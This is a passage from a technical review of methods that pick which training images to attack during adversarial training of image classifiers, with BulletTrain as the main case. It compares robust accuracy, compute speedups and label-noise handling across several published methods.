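so more hard examples mean less weight on the robust feature. With 40,000 normal and 10,000 hard examples, the weight falls only from 1 to 0.97. By their own formula, even that affects robust accuracy on normal examples only if the classifier has a nonzero offset b. If b is zero, adding hard examples makes no difference to it.

### Is a hard example a misclassified one?

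The removal experiments support the claim that some images damage robust training. They give much less support to the claim that attacking an image the network currently misclassifies damages the network, because an image's difficulty is measured over many epochs and doesn't show whether the network misclassifies it in a particular one.

Most of the damage appears after the learning rate falls, when the network has begun to fit the hard images. By the end of training, very few training images may still be misclassified. *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) reports that a ResNet-18 trained with PGD on CIFAR-100 correctly classified over 99% of its clean training images and 85% of the attacked ones. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' measurements, in which the network's errors on clean and attacked versions of the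 hard images diverged after the learning rate was cut.

Many hard images have therefore probably become boundary examples by the time they do the most harm, so BulletTrain would attack them at full strength. It would spare them early in training, when the network still misclassifies them, but it would not prevent the late memorisation that Lee and colleagues describe.

Dong and colleagues' measure of difficulty is even less tied to misclassification. They count how often the network classifies the attacked version of an image correctly, so an image that it always classifies correctly when clean but never when attacked gets the lowest possible score. They suspect that their low-scoring images lie close to the decision boundary. BulletTrain found such examples essential on MNIST. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless only a small subset of the boundary examples harms the network, or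 the effect differs between MNIST and CIFAR-10.

Lee and colleagues' theorem about gradients also concerns a different group, correctly classified examples. It shows that in a linear model, an attack widens the difference in gradient size between a correctly classified example near the boundary and one further away. In the four-point example, the boundary point (0.55, 0.55) pulls harder than the robust point (1, 1) by 0.371 when both are clean and by 0.604 when both are attacked. For the misclassified point (0.1, 0.1), the difference is 0.975 in both cases. The theorem explains why attacks amplify examples near the boundary, but gives no reason to think they amplify badly misclassified ones.

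### Wrong labels and rare images

The case for harm is clearest when the label is wrong. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog", a network that classifies it as a cat is right, but BulletTrain would count the image as misclassified. Attacking the image makes it look even more like a cat, and the network is then trained to classify it as a dog.

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Outlier Robust Adversarial Training*, deal with such images by ignoring the largest losses. Their method, ORAT, attacks all n training examples, ranks them by loss from largest to smallest, and averages only the losses from rank m + 1 to rank k:

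$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k} \ell_{[i]}$$

Here ℓ_[i] is the i-th largest loss. Skipping the m largest losses is meant to remove examples with wrong labels, and skipping the smallest losses keeps very easy examples from dominating. In the four-point example, the attacked logistic losses are 5.01, 2.58, 0.97 and 0.02. The point (0.1, 0.1) accounts for 58% of the total. With m = 1 and k = 4, ORAT drops that point, and the average loss falls from 2.14 to 1.19.

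Hu and colleagues gave wrong labels to a random 20% of the CIFAR-10 training images. The accuracy of a small network trained with standard adversarial training then fell from 33.34% to 25.54% under PGD-20. Under AutoAttack, again with wrong labels in the data, ORAT scored 23.35% on CIFAR-10, barely above the 23.06% of standard adversarial training. Its gain was larger on CIFAR-100, where it scored 12.22% against 9.89%. GAIRAT and MAIL, which put extra weight on examples that the network gets wrong, scored only 20.57% and 18.95% on CIFAR-10.

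Removing suspect images before adversarial training worked less well than ignoring them during training, as ORAT does. On CIFAR-100 with 10% wrong labels and a budget of 2/255, accuracy under PGD-20 was 19.59% with advance removal, 20.25% with standard training and 22.27% with ORAT. Filtering in advance can discard good images, and its mistakes are permanent. A weakness of ORAT is that someone has to choose m and k, and Hu and colleagues searched for good values on each dataset.

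Without added label errors, ORAT raised PGD-20 accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 25.46% to 27.22%, but on CIFAR-10 it gained only 0.12 points. Wrong labels are rare in the standard datasets. Dong and colleagues inspected their hardest CIFAR-10 images and concluded that label errors did not fully explain the difficulty. Many of these images are ambiguous or unusual for their class.

Xu, Liu and colleagues studied the unusual ones. They use a memorisation value that compares two probabilities:

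$$\mathrm{mem}(x) = \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid x \text{ in training}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } x \mid x \text{ left out}]$$

If networks classify an image correctly 90% of the time after training on it and 30% of the time otherwise, its value is 0.6. Images with a value above 0.15 count as atypical, and they make up about 40% of CIFAR-100. Computing the value requires training many networks with and without the image, so it is more practical for research than for routine training.

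During adversarial training, clean accuracy on atypical test images rose to nearly 40%, but robust accuracy on them stayed at about 10% throughout. Training on atypical images also reduced accuracy on typical ones. A ResNet-18 trained without atypical images scored 92% clean and 52% robust on typical test images, while one trained with all of them scored 85% and 44%, despite having far more data. Xu, Liu and colleagues suggest that the harmful images resemble another class, such as a plate that looks like an apple, so learning them makes it harder for the network to distinguish the two classes.

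These are last-epoch figures, and the decline began only after epoch 100, so robust overfitting is again involved. The paper's remedy multiplies the weight of an atypical image by exp(−αq) when the network misclassifies its attacked version, where q is the highest probability given to a wrong class and α sets the strength. With α = 1 and q = 0.8, the weight is 0.45. Combined with an extra loss that keeps the classes apart, this method reached 59.5% clean accuracy and 27.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100. Early stopping alone was about as robust, since standard training stopped at its most robust epoch had 27.4% robust accuracy, though its clean accuracy was lower, at 56.9%.

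Discarding every unusual image would be a mistake. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019), in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*, found that networks trained only on well-represented images were more robust, and that almost all of their lost accuracy was on outlying test images. But after they filtered out erroneous and misleading examples, training only on outliers gave higher overall accuracy than training on the same number of well-represented images. The training set should keep correctly labelled images of a rare dog breed and exclude mislabelled images of cats, even though both can have a high loss.

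### Attack, leave clean, remove or soften

Lee and colleagues prefer to keep the hard images and weaken their labels. Label smoothing replaces the target probability of one for the correct class with something lower and shares the remainder among the other classes. Their version, difficulty proportional label smoothing, sets the target for the correct class to

$$1 - (1-\lambda)\,s$$

where s is the image's difficulty, scaled from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, and λ is the target for the hardest image. On CIFAR-10 they used λ = 0.5. An image with a difficulty of 0.6 then has a target of 0.7 for the correct class and about 0.03 for each of the other nine.

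The table gives their CIFAR-10 results for PGD training. The network trained normally for 90 epochs before each change took effect.

| Treatment | Clean accuracy | PGD | Adaptive Auto Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack everything, ordinary labels | 87.19% | 56.44% | 51.80% |
| Remove hardest 10% | 86.44% | 56.18% | 52.56% |
| Remove hardest 20% | 84.70% | – | 53.36% |
| Attack everything, less weight on harder images | 86.10% | 57.32% | 53.20% |
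| Attack everything, soften all labels equally | 86.96% | 57.20% | 51.99% |
| Attack everything, soften labels by difficulty | 87.13% | 58.43% | 54.03% |

Softening labels by difficulty made the network more robust than removal did and barely reduced clean accuracy. Softening all labels by the same average amount helped very little, so the benefit depends on which images get the softer labels. Softening by difficulty also raised robust accuracy from 83.04% to 84.51% at 2/255, where removal did harm.

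This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that attacks on hard images are harmful. The best-performing network was still trained with full-strength attacks on every hard image, but softer labels meant it didn't have to be as confident in its predictions. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the method also softens the labels of moderately difficult images that removal leaves unchanged, but it suggests that requiring confident predictions does more damage than perturbing the images.

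Lee and colleagues did not try training on clean versions of the hard images, as BulletTrain does with misclassified ones. Other researchers have compared attacking images with leaving them clean, including Tong and colleagues, whose one-step experiment favoured attacking. But none of these studies compares leaving images clean with removing the same images or softening their labels. A direct test would take Lee and colleagues' 10,000 hardest images and, from epoch 90, train on clean versions of them. One run would always use the clean versions, and another would use them only while the network misclassifies the images.

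There is some reason to expect the first of those runs to do well. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that atypical images did not hurt performance on typical ones under ordinary training, where the network has to fit each image but not every perturbed version within the attack budget. Training on clean versions might therefore preserve the clean accuracy that is lost when the images are removed, without the loss of robustness that comes from memorising attacked versions.

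## How does training skip these examples, and how much compute does it save?

The practical version of BulletTrain sorts each batch using one forward pass and an estimate. The MNIST experiment sorted examples with a separate ten-step attack, which would use up the compute that BulletTrain saves.

### Sorting one batch

The network first classifies the clean images. For each image, BulletTrain calculates how unevenly the network spreads its probabilities over the K classes, and attaches a sign:

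$$\mathrm{SVar}(x) = \pm\,\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big(p_k(x) - \frac{1}{K}\Big)^2$$

The signed prediction variance is positive if the prediction is correct and negative if it is wrong. With ten classes, it ranges from −0.09 for a completely confident mistake to 0.09 for a completely confident correct answer. It is near zero when the network assigns similar probabilities to all the classes.

The sign alone identifies the misclassified examples. Comparing a prediction with a label takes almost no time, and TRADES and MART already compute the clean predictions for their losses. Standard PGD training doesn't, so the rule adds a forward pass for each image. An attack step consists of a forward pass and a backward pass, and the backward pass usually takes about twice as long as the forward pass, so the extra work is about a third of one attack step.

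BulletTrain separates boundary examples from robust ones without an attack by assuming that the network is more confident about images further from the decision boundary. It ranks the correctly classified images by the variance of their predicted probabilities, which is only a rough guide to that distance. Suppose the network gives one image probabilities of 0.5 for the correct class and 0.4 for one wrong class, and gives another image 0.5 for the correct class and about 0.06 for each of the other nine. The variances are 0.031 and 0.018, so BulletTrain ranks the second image as closer to the boundary, even though the first has a much more probable wrong class. Still, Hua and colleagues found that the three groups mostly fell in the right order, and that cross-entropy loss and gradient size worked about as well as variance.

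A ranking also needs a cut-off. BulletTrain keeps a running estimate of the robust share, F_R, and updates it after each batch:

$$F_R \leftarrow p\,F_R + (1-p)\,\gamma A$$

A is the share of the batch that the network classified correctly after BulletTrain's attacks. The momentum p controls how slowly the estimate changes, and γ is a scaling factor, set to 0.8 in the main CIFAR-10 experiments. The estimate from earlier batches is usable because robust accuracy changes little from one batch to the next. As a precaution, γ scales the estimate down, which moves doubtful images into the boundary group, where they get the full attack.

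In a batch of 100 images with an estimated robust share of 0.54, the network might misclassify 18 images, which get no attack steps. The 54 images with the highest signed variance count as robust and get two steps each. The remaining 28 count as boundary examples and get ten each. If the network then classifies 68 of the 100 correctly, γA is 0.544. With a momentum of 0.9, the new estimate is 0.5404, so the next batch will use almost the same cut-off.

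The estimate starts at zero, so in the first batches every correctly classified image gets ten attack steps. This takes little compute, because an untrained network classifies few images correctly.

The scaling factor γ also prevents a feedback loop. If robust examples get no attack steps, they all count as having survived. With γ = 1, the estimate could then never fall, and it would rise whenever an image in the boundary group withstood its attack. With γ = 0.8, it settles at 0.8 times A. In a TRADES run with no steps for robust examples, the robust group averaged 55% of the batch, so A must have averaged about 69%. The other 14 points came from the boundary group, which was 26% of the batch. About half of the images that received the full attack therefore withstood it, which means they were robust examples sorted into the wrong group. Accuracy barely changed when Hua and colleagues varied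 γ between 0.65 and 0.9, so a higher γ could probably avoid some of those attacks.

### The speedup formula

BulletTrain replaces the ten attack passes per image with an average over the groups:

$$\text{speedup} = \frac{N+1}{F_B N_B + F_R N_R + F_O N_O + 1}$$

Each F is a group's average share of the training examples, and each N is the number of attack steps used on that group. The subscripts B, R and O stand for boundary, robust and misclassified ("outlier") examples. N without a subscript is the number of steps in the original method.

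In the main TRADES run on CIFAR-10, 0.28 of the images were boundary, 0.54 were robust and 0.18 were misclassified. BulletTrain takes ten attack steps on boundary images, two on robust images and none on misclassified ones, so the average image needs 2.8 + 1.08 + 0 + 1 = 4.88 passes. Ordinary TRADES needs 11, which is about 2.25 times as many. Hua and colleagues report 2.3. Ordinary TRADES took 44.78 hours for 76 epochs on one GPU, and BulletTrain was 2.2 times as fast, so it took about 20 hours.

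| Base method | Steps on robust examples | Boundary share | Robust share | Misclassified share | Calculated speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 0 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.18 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| TRADES | 2 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| MART | 1 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| MART | 2 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 2.2 | 1.9 |

The main TRADES run lost almost no robust accuracy under PGD, even with 1,000 steps. Hua and colleagues report no AutoAttack results. The captions of their TRADES and MART tables mistakenly list 0.8, the value of γ, as ε. The perturbation budget ε was 0.031, or about 8/255.

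Giving robust examples no steps lowers robust accuracy by several points, but it can suit someone who wants higher clean accuracy. TRADES can also trade robust accuracy for clean accuracy by weakening its consistency term. With λ = 1, it reached 88.64% clean and 49.14% robust accuracy using the full amount of compute. BulletTrain with no steps on robust examples reached 87.50% and 52.10% with about a third of the calculated compute.

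### Which group provides the saving?

Hua and colleagues don't report how much of the speedup comes from each rule, but we can calculate it from the share of images each rule affects. In the TRADES run, skipping misclassified examples saves ten steps on 18% of the images, an average of 1.8 passes per image. Cutting robust examples from ten steps to two saves eight steps on 54% of the images, an average of 4.32 passes per image.

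| Rule | TRADES, passes per image | TRADES speedup | MART, passes per image | MART speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps on everything | 11 | 1 | 11 | 1 |
| Skip misclassified examples only | 9.20 | 1.20 | 8.40 | 1.31 |
| Two steps on robust examples only | 6.68 | 1.65 | 7.56 | 1.46 |
| Both | 4.88 | 2.25 | 4.96 | 2.22 |

Robust examples provide 71% of the saving with TRADES and 57% with MART. MART saved more on misclassified examples because it had more of them. Applied to the TRADES run's 44.78 hours, the formula gives a saving of about 7 hours from misclassified examples and nearly 18 from robust ones.

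The 1.8 passes saved by skipping misclassified examples are a larger share of the compute when robust examples already get only two steps. Skipping cuts the compute by 16% on its own, but cuts what remains after the two-step limit by 27%. It therefore raises the speedup from 1 to 1.20 without that limit and from 1.65 to 2.25 with it.

For standard PGD training, the extra forward pass would reduce the speedup from 1.20 to about 1.15. The saving would also be smaller if the attack takes a smaller share of the running time than the number of passes implies. In the ten-step timings given earlier for smaller networks, the attack took 72 to 83% of the time. Skipping 18% of the attack work would then give a speedup of 1.15 to 1.18, not counting any extra forward pass.

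These figures mean that the argument about negative margins alone justifies only a modest speedup. Most of BulletTrain's advantage depends on a separate claim, that a weak attack is enough for examples with large margins.

### As training accuracy rises

The shares above are averages over a whole training run. If a is the network's clean accuracy on the training images at a given moment, skipping only the misclassified ones speeds up training by a factor of 11/(10a + 1).

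| Clean training accuracy | Passes per image | Speedup | Compute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.0 | 5.50 | 82% |
| 50% | 6.0 | 1.83 | 45% |
| 82% | 9.2 | 1.20 | 16% |
| 90% | 10.0 | 1.10 | 9% |
| 95% | 10.5 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 99% | 10.9 | 1.01 | 1% |

The rule saves the most compute at the start of training and may save almost none by the end. The robust CIFAR-10 networks in *VanillaBench* (2026), a comparison of robust and ordinary classifiers, have clean accuracies of 82 to 94% on test images. Accuracy is normally higher on training images, so for networks like these the rule would speed up late training by a factor of at most 1.06 to 1.20. The ResNet-18 mentioned earlier classified over 99% of its clean CIFAR-100 training images correctly, so the rule could have saved only about 1% of the compute at that point.

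Skipping saves more compute on harder datasets, because the network misclassifies more examples. The robust ImageNet networks in *VanillaBench* have clean accuracies of 50 to 84%. If training accuracy were similar, the speedup would be between 1.17 and 1.83. Longer training runs reduce the speedup, because they add epochs at high accuracy, which have fewer examples to skip than the early epochs.

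BulletTrain's overall speedup is less sensitive to accuracy, because an image that the network learns to classify may move directly to the robust group. If all the misclassified images in the TRADES run became robust examples, the speedup would fall only from 2.25 to 2.10, but if they all became boundary examples, it would fall to 1.65. Late training is closer to the 2.10 case. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tracked the groups over 200 epochs on CIFAR-10 in *Less is More*, and found that the misclassified and boundary groups both shrank while the robust group came to dominate.

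### Fewer steps for every image

A simpler way to save compute is to shorten the attack on every image. Hua and colleagues compared this with BulletTrain, using TRADES on CIFAR-10. To give every image the same number of attack steps, they adapted FAST, a one-step training method, to take several. In these runs, BulletTrain used two steps on robust examples and none on misclassified ones, with γ set to 0.75.

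| Attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Calculated speedup | Measured speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps on everything | 85.43% | 50.56% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| 3 steps on everything | 84.47% | 53.52% | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 steps on everything | 84.12% | 54.45% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| BulletTrain, 3 steps on boundary examples | 86.66% | 55.93% | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| BulletTrain, 6 steps on boundary examples | 86.28% | 56.00% | 2.8 | 2.6 |

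At the same speed, BulletTrain was 5.4 points more robust than two-step training. Cutting the attack on boundary examples from ten steps to three reduced its robustness very little from 56.35%. Most of the compute spent on boundary examples may therefore be unnecessary too, at least by this measure of robustness.

Using compute where it matters can't fully explain BulletTrain's advantage, although Hua and colleagues credit it for the result. The fastest BulletTrain run never took more than three steps on any image, yet it was 2.4 points more robust than taking three steps on all of them. Doing strictly less work would help only if the skipped attacks did harm. If they did that much harm, ordinary TRADES should also have been less robust, but it takes ten steps on every image and had the highest robust accuracy of all, at 56.61%. The multi-step version of FAST more likely differed in some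 other way, such as its step size. The comparison shows that BulletTrain's settings worked well with little compute, but it exaggerates how much of the benefit comes from choosing examples.

One-step training with FAST produced far less robust models in the same experiments. TRADES with FAST trained 3.7 times as fast in practice but reached only 4.48% robust accuracy, and MART with FAST reached 0.20%. Another shortcut, YOPO, runs most of the attack's updates through only the first layer of the network. TRADES with YOPO trained 3.1 times as fast and reached 46.60% robust accuracy.

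One-step methods have improved since 2021. In the 2026 benchmark by Pan and Yao, PGD training with weight averaging scored 50.49% under AutoAttack. Two one-step methods came close. NuAT scored 50.10% and trained 2.4 times as fast as PGD, and FGSM-PGI scored 49.89% and trained 2.7 times as fast. FAST, listed there as FGSM-RS, averaged 43.09%, with a standard deviation of more than five points over three runs. A 2.2-fold speedup is therefore no longer unusual, although the benchmark used a smaller network than BulletTrain's and a different training loss.

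Skipping the attack on misclassified examples saves little compute in a one-step method, which needs only two passes per image. With 18% of images misclassified, skipping would reduce the average to 1.82 passes, a speedup of at most 1.10 times.

### When skipped attacks save no time

The speedup formula assumes that attacking half as many images takes half as long. This is true only if the GPU is working at capacity. Each attack step has fixed overhead, such as launching operations and allocating memory, and a GPU with spare capacity processes a full batch about as quickly as part of one.

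The formula fits a GPU that is already fully used, although Hua and colleagues say it assumes unlimited parallel hardware. On unlimited parallel hardware, BulletTrain would save no time, because the ten steps on the boundary examples have to run one after another before the update, however few images are involved.

In *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, Zhan, Wang and Xiong (2025) measured how many images they could attack at once before the attack took longer. For ResNet-18, the limit was about six batches of 128 images on a server with four RTX 6000 Ada GPUs, and one batch on a single RTX 4090. For the larger WideResNet-34-10 on the same RTX 4090, it was 16 images.

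BulletTrain's original timings come from a single GPU and WideResNet-34-10, which explains why the measured speedup was so close to the calculated one. On the four-GPU server, BulletTrain made ResNet-18 training slower, increasing the time from 185 to 213 minutes for TRADES and from 162 to 173 minutes for standard PGD training. Part of the extra time may come from attacking the robust examples separately, which adds time when a small batch takes as long to process as a large one.

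Li and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and BulletTrain made their TRADES training 2.16 times as fast and their MART training 1.65 times as fast. Their ordinary TRADES run took 416 seconds per epoch, while the one on the four-GPU server took about 93 seconds. Their hardware was probably slower and had no spare capacity, so the two sets of timings don't conflict.

To save time on a fast server, the training program has to collect the selected images from several batches and attack them together. Zhan and colleagues' method, AttackRider, does this. If 30% of images are boundary examples and the goal is to attack two full batches' worth of images together, AttackRider reads seven batches at once. After the attack, it shuffles the attacked and clean images together, divides them into batches of the original size and updates the network once for each batch.

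The last two stages improved accuracy under AutoAttack. BulletTrain with TRADES scored 48.50% with this packing, 43.52% without the shuffling, and 42.64% with one large update in place of several small ones.

Packing images from several batches into one attack cut the time for BulletTrain with TRADES from 213 minutes to 62. Packing also works without BulletTrain. Ordinary TRADES took 65 minutes and scored 48.82% when it attacked six whole batches at a time, so choosing examples saved only three minutes. When BulletTrain also aimed to fill six batches with images for each attack, it took 50 minutes, 1.3 times as fast as ordinary TRADES, but its score fell to 47.27%. Each attack then covered about 22 batches, so the network had changed many times before it trained on the last of the attacked images.

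The gain is small because neither method reduces the number of weight updates. Once packing has made the attacks fast, the updates take up most of the training time, and skipping more attacks can't make the updates faster.

### AutoAttack results

Li et al. and Zhan et al. also report the AutoAttack results missing from the original paper. All the networks in the table are ResNet-18.

| Source and dataset | Base method | Robust accuracy without BulletTrain | Robust accuracy with BulletTrain | Change |
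|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 49.06% | 47.93% | −1.13 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.94% | 43.77% | −3.17 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 23.39% | 23.85% | +0.46 |
| Li and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | MART | 22.66% | 21.55% | −1.11 |
| Zhan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | Standard PGD | 46.72% | 45.58% | −1.14 |
| Zhan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 48.72% | 48.82% | +0.10 |
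| Zhan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | Standard PGD | 24.62% | 22.22% | −2.40 |
| Zhan and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | TRADES | 25.13% | 24.74% | −0.39 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | Standard PGD | 16.15% | 12.52% | −3.63 |
| Zhan and colleagues, Tiny-ImageNet | TRADES | 14.52% | 13.98% | −0.54 |

BulletTrain raised clean accuracy in all ten comparisons but lowered robust accuracy in eight, though the losses with TRADES were small. The loss with MART on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the original paper, where BulletTrain appeared to make MART more robust under PGD-20. Li and colleagues' MART network lost less under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts (1.95 points) than under AutoAttack, so the original paper may have missed part of the loss by using a weaker attack. Li and colleagues also used a smaller network, which could contribute to the difference.

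The tie between TRADES and BulletTrain on CIFAR-10 in Zhan and colleagues' results may make BulletTrain look better than it is. An example file name in their code repository, zxzhan's *AttackRider*, includes "beta10.0", which suggests that they gave the consistency term a weight of 10, instead of the usual 6, when they combined BulletTrain with TRADES. If they used 6 for ordinary TRADES, the heavier term could have made up for robustness lost elsewhere.

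With standard PGD training, which has no consistency term, BulletTrain lost 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.4 on CIFAR-100 and 3.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. Networks misclassify more images on the harder datasets, so BulletTrain leaves more images clean. The robust group is probably smaller on those datasets, so the weaker attacks on that group are a less likely cause of the larger losses. The losses would be expected to grow in this way if attacking misclassified examples contributes to robustness. The evidence is indirect, because BulletTrain changed how it treated both misclassified and robust examples in every run.

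## What other rules choose which examples to attack?

BulletTrain leaves an example clean if the network misclassifies it. Most other selection methods rank examples by some measure of difficulty or instability and attack the top-ranked ones, often without checking whether the prediction is right. Comparing these methods shows what happens when misclassified examples can be selected for attack like any others, and how much the choice of examples matters.

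### Sampling by the size of the margin

Ye and colleagues use the logit margin but ignore its sign. Each example in a batch gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{1}{|\mathrm{margin}(x)| + c}$$

where c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights, divided by their sum, become probabilities, and the method uses them to draw a quarter of the batch for a ten-step attack. During the first two epochs, when margins are unreliable, it draws at random. The network also trains on the clean version of every image.

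An example with a margin of −0.5 is therefore as likely to be attacked as one with a margin of 0.5. The method is least likely to draw examples with large negative or positive margins, which are badly misclassified or safely correct. The table shows the probabilities if the method drew one of the four points in the linear example. The last column shows each point's share of the total increase in pull from attacks, using the increases calculated earlier.

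| Point | Group | Clean score | Chance of selection | Share of increase in pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0.1) | misclassified | −4 | 8% | 3% |
| (0.3, 0.4) | misclassified | −1.5 | 21% | 28% |
| (0.55, 0.55) | boundary | 0.5 | 64% | 65% |
| (1, 1) | robust | 5 | 6% | 3% |

The values in the two columns are close. By this measure, sampling by margin size suits the logistic loss better than BulletTrain's rule, which would not attack the point (0.3, 0.4).

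Ye and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and tested it with 40 steps of PGD:

| Images attacked in each batch | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All | 78.73% | 38.02% |
| A quarter, by margin | 79.32% | 40.25% |
| A quarter, by gradient | 73.48% | 32.19% |
| A quarter, at random | 71.28% | 30.23% |
| None | 89.27% | 11.55% |

The gradient rule favours images whose weight gradient points in the same direction as the batch average. Misclassified images tend to have large gradients, so the average probably points closer to their direction, and the rule may select many of them. That would fit BulletTrain's argument, but Ye and colleagues don't report which images the rule selected.

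The margin rule's lead over full PGD training is weak evidence, because the baseline is poor. In *Robust Alignment*, standard robust training of the same type of network reached 51.81% under ten-step PGD. The test attack also looks weak. A network with no robust training kept 11.55% accuracy under it, whereas Asante and colleagues measured 0.00% for such a network under a 50-step attack with the same stated budget. Ye and colleagues list AutoAttack among their tests but give no results for it.

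Training took 198.53 minutes with the margin rule and 255.62 with full PGD, a speedup of 1.29, although Ye and colleagues describe it as "nearly a 2× reduction". An average image needs 3.75 passes instead of 11 (2.5 for the attack, 1 for its clean version and 0.25 for training on attacked copies), so the speedup would be 2.9-fold if time depended only on the number of passes. Fixed overhead may account for much of the difference between the expected and measured speedups, as it did when BulletTrain ran on an under-used GPU.

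### Measuring how far the outputs move

Asante and colleagues object that a margin describes the network at a single point and not in the surrounding neighbourhood. Their method, augmentation-guided adversarial training or AGAT, makes an altered copy x̃ of each image by operations such as flipping, shifting or erasing a patch. It then calculates

$$\mathrm{ALS}(x) = \frac{\|f(x) - f(\tilde{x})\|_2}{\|x - \tilde{x}\|_2 + \eta}$$

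where f gives the logits and η is a small constant. The score, called augmentation-based local stability, is the change in the outputs divided by the change in the image, so despite its name a high score means instability. AGAT attacks the 20 or 30% of each batch with the highest scores and trains on clean versions of the rest.

They support the objection with a theorem: an example can have as large a margin and as small a loss as one likes while the outputs around it change as steeply as one likes. The proof builds a two-class network with the logits

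$$f_1(z) = A - n\langle z - x_0, u\rangle, \qquad f_2(z) = 0$$

where u is a direction of length one. At the point x₀, the margin is A and the loss is log(1 + e^(−A)). With A = 10, the loss is only 0.00005. With n = 1,000, however, moving a distance of 0.01 in the direction u brings the margin down to zero.

The same construction shows a weakness in AGAT's score. The distance to the decision boundary is A/n, so it depends on both the margin and the slope. If A were 1,000 instead of 10, the boundary would be 100 times as far away, but the score would be the same. In the four-point example, the slope is the same everywhere, so AGAT's ranking of those points would depend only on how each one happened to be altered.

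Another theorem bounds the score by the steepest slope in the neighbourhood, provided the altered copy lies inside it. A flip or an erased patch usually changes many pixels by far more than 8/255, so a high score is evidence of steep changes over a much wider region than the attack can reach.

AGAT can select misclassified examples, because its score uses neither the label nor the predicted class. Its CIFAR-10 networks classified 74 to 77% of clean test images correctly. If the score were unrelated to correctness and training accuracy were similar, about a quarter of the attacks late in training would go to misclassified images, or about half on CIFAR-100. The true share could be higher if errors cluster where the outputs change steeply, or lower if confident correct predictions have larger logits that can change more. Asante and colleagues report the mix of classes among the selected images,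 but not how many were misclassified.

They compared several rules under 50 steps of PGD, averaging three runs. These are the results when each rule attacked 20% of every batch:

| Dataset | Attack all | Random | Ye and colleagues' margin rule | AGAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.86% | 91.82% | 91.60% | 93.52% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.09% | 31.95% | 31.92% | 38.49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.21% | 10.22% | 12.83% | 18.27% |
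| Tiny-ImageNet | 8.81% | 8.79% | 5.85% | 12.90% |

The margin rule's ten-point lead over random selection on CIFAR-10 disappeared in this retest. The rule did better than random selection on CIFAR-100 and worse on Tiny-ImageNet. AGAT beat both on all four datasets and beat full PGD training on all but MNIST.

These baselines are low too. On the three harder datasets, Zhan and colleagues' standard PGD training scored higher under AutoAttack than AGAT did under the weaker attack used to test it. Asante and colleagues' networks may have trained too briefly, since even ordinary training reached only 83.46% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Attacking fewer images makes the task easier to learn, which could help in a short run but not in a longer one.

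The time savings vary widely. Training on CIFAR-10 took 16.13 minutes with AGAT attacking 20% of images and 18.73 minutes with full PGD, a speedup of 1.16 times. If attack time had fallen in proportion to the number of images attacked, training would have taken about 6 minutes plus scoring time. Reducing the attacked share from 30% to 20% saved only 0.2 minutes, so most of the remaining time probably went on scoring and fixed overhead.

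On CIFAR-100, AGAT cut the reported time from 36.63 minutes to 15.95, but that comparison probably overstates its speedup. CIFAR-10 is the same size, so each method should take about as long on both datasets. The selective methods did, but full PGD took almost twice as long on CIFAR-100, and ordinary training took 2.5 times as long. On Tiny-ImageNet, AGAT halved the time, from 230.21 minutes to 114.03.

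Asante and colleagues' version of the margin rule took about 100 minutes on CIFAR-10, five times as long as attacking every example. Computing the logit margin takes only one forward pass, so the extra time probably comes from their implementation.

AGAT has a simpler predecessor. Gupta and Narayan (2023), in *Do we need entire training data for adversarial training?*, changed each pixel by a random amount of up to 60 on the 0–255 scale, or drew a few grid lines across the image. They attacked only the images whose predicted class changed, about 30 to 40% of the training set, and renewed the selection every four epochs. A misclassified image is also selected if the change alters its wrong prediction. Only every third training iteration used attacks.

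With one-step training on CIFAR-10, this cut the time from 49.7 hours to 25.1. Robust accuracy fell from 86.10% to 85.46%, but this was measured at a perturbation budget of 4/255, half the usual one. Gupta and Narayan report no test with a multi-step attack. This is a serious omission because models trained with one-step attacks can lose their robustness to stronger attacks without anyone noticing.

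### Stopping the attack early

Zhang and colleagues' friendly adversarial training limits the attack on each image without ranking the images. It checks the network's prediction before each PGD step and allows at most τ steps after the first wrong prediction, so a misclassified image gets at most τ steps and a robust one gets the full attack.

In their experiments, robust accuracy rose as τ went from zero to about two and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. The early rise might mean that misclassified examples benefit from a small perturbation. But a higher τ also lengthens the attack on boundary examples, which could produce the same result.

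The method lost little robustness under fairly strong attacks. With TRADES on WideResNet-34-10, its accuracy was 86.60% on clean examples and 55.34% under 100-step PGD, compared with 84.92% and 55.47% for ordinary TRADES. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which maximises a different loss, its accuracy was 54.29%, compared with 54.47% for ordinary TRADES.

Zhang and colleagues counted attack steps instead of timing their runs. The average number of steps rose during training as the network became harder to fool, with small jumps when they cut the learning rate at epochs 60 and 90. Friendly training therefore saves less compute as robust examples become more common, whereas BulletTrain saves most of its compute on those examples. With the group shares from BulletTrain's TRADES run, friendly training could be at most 1.65 times as fast as a full ten-step attack, even if one step were enough to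 flip every boundary example.

### Ranking by entropy or loss

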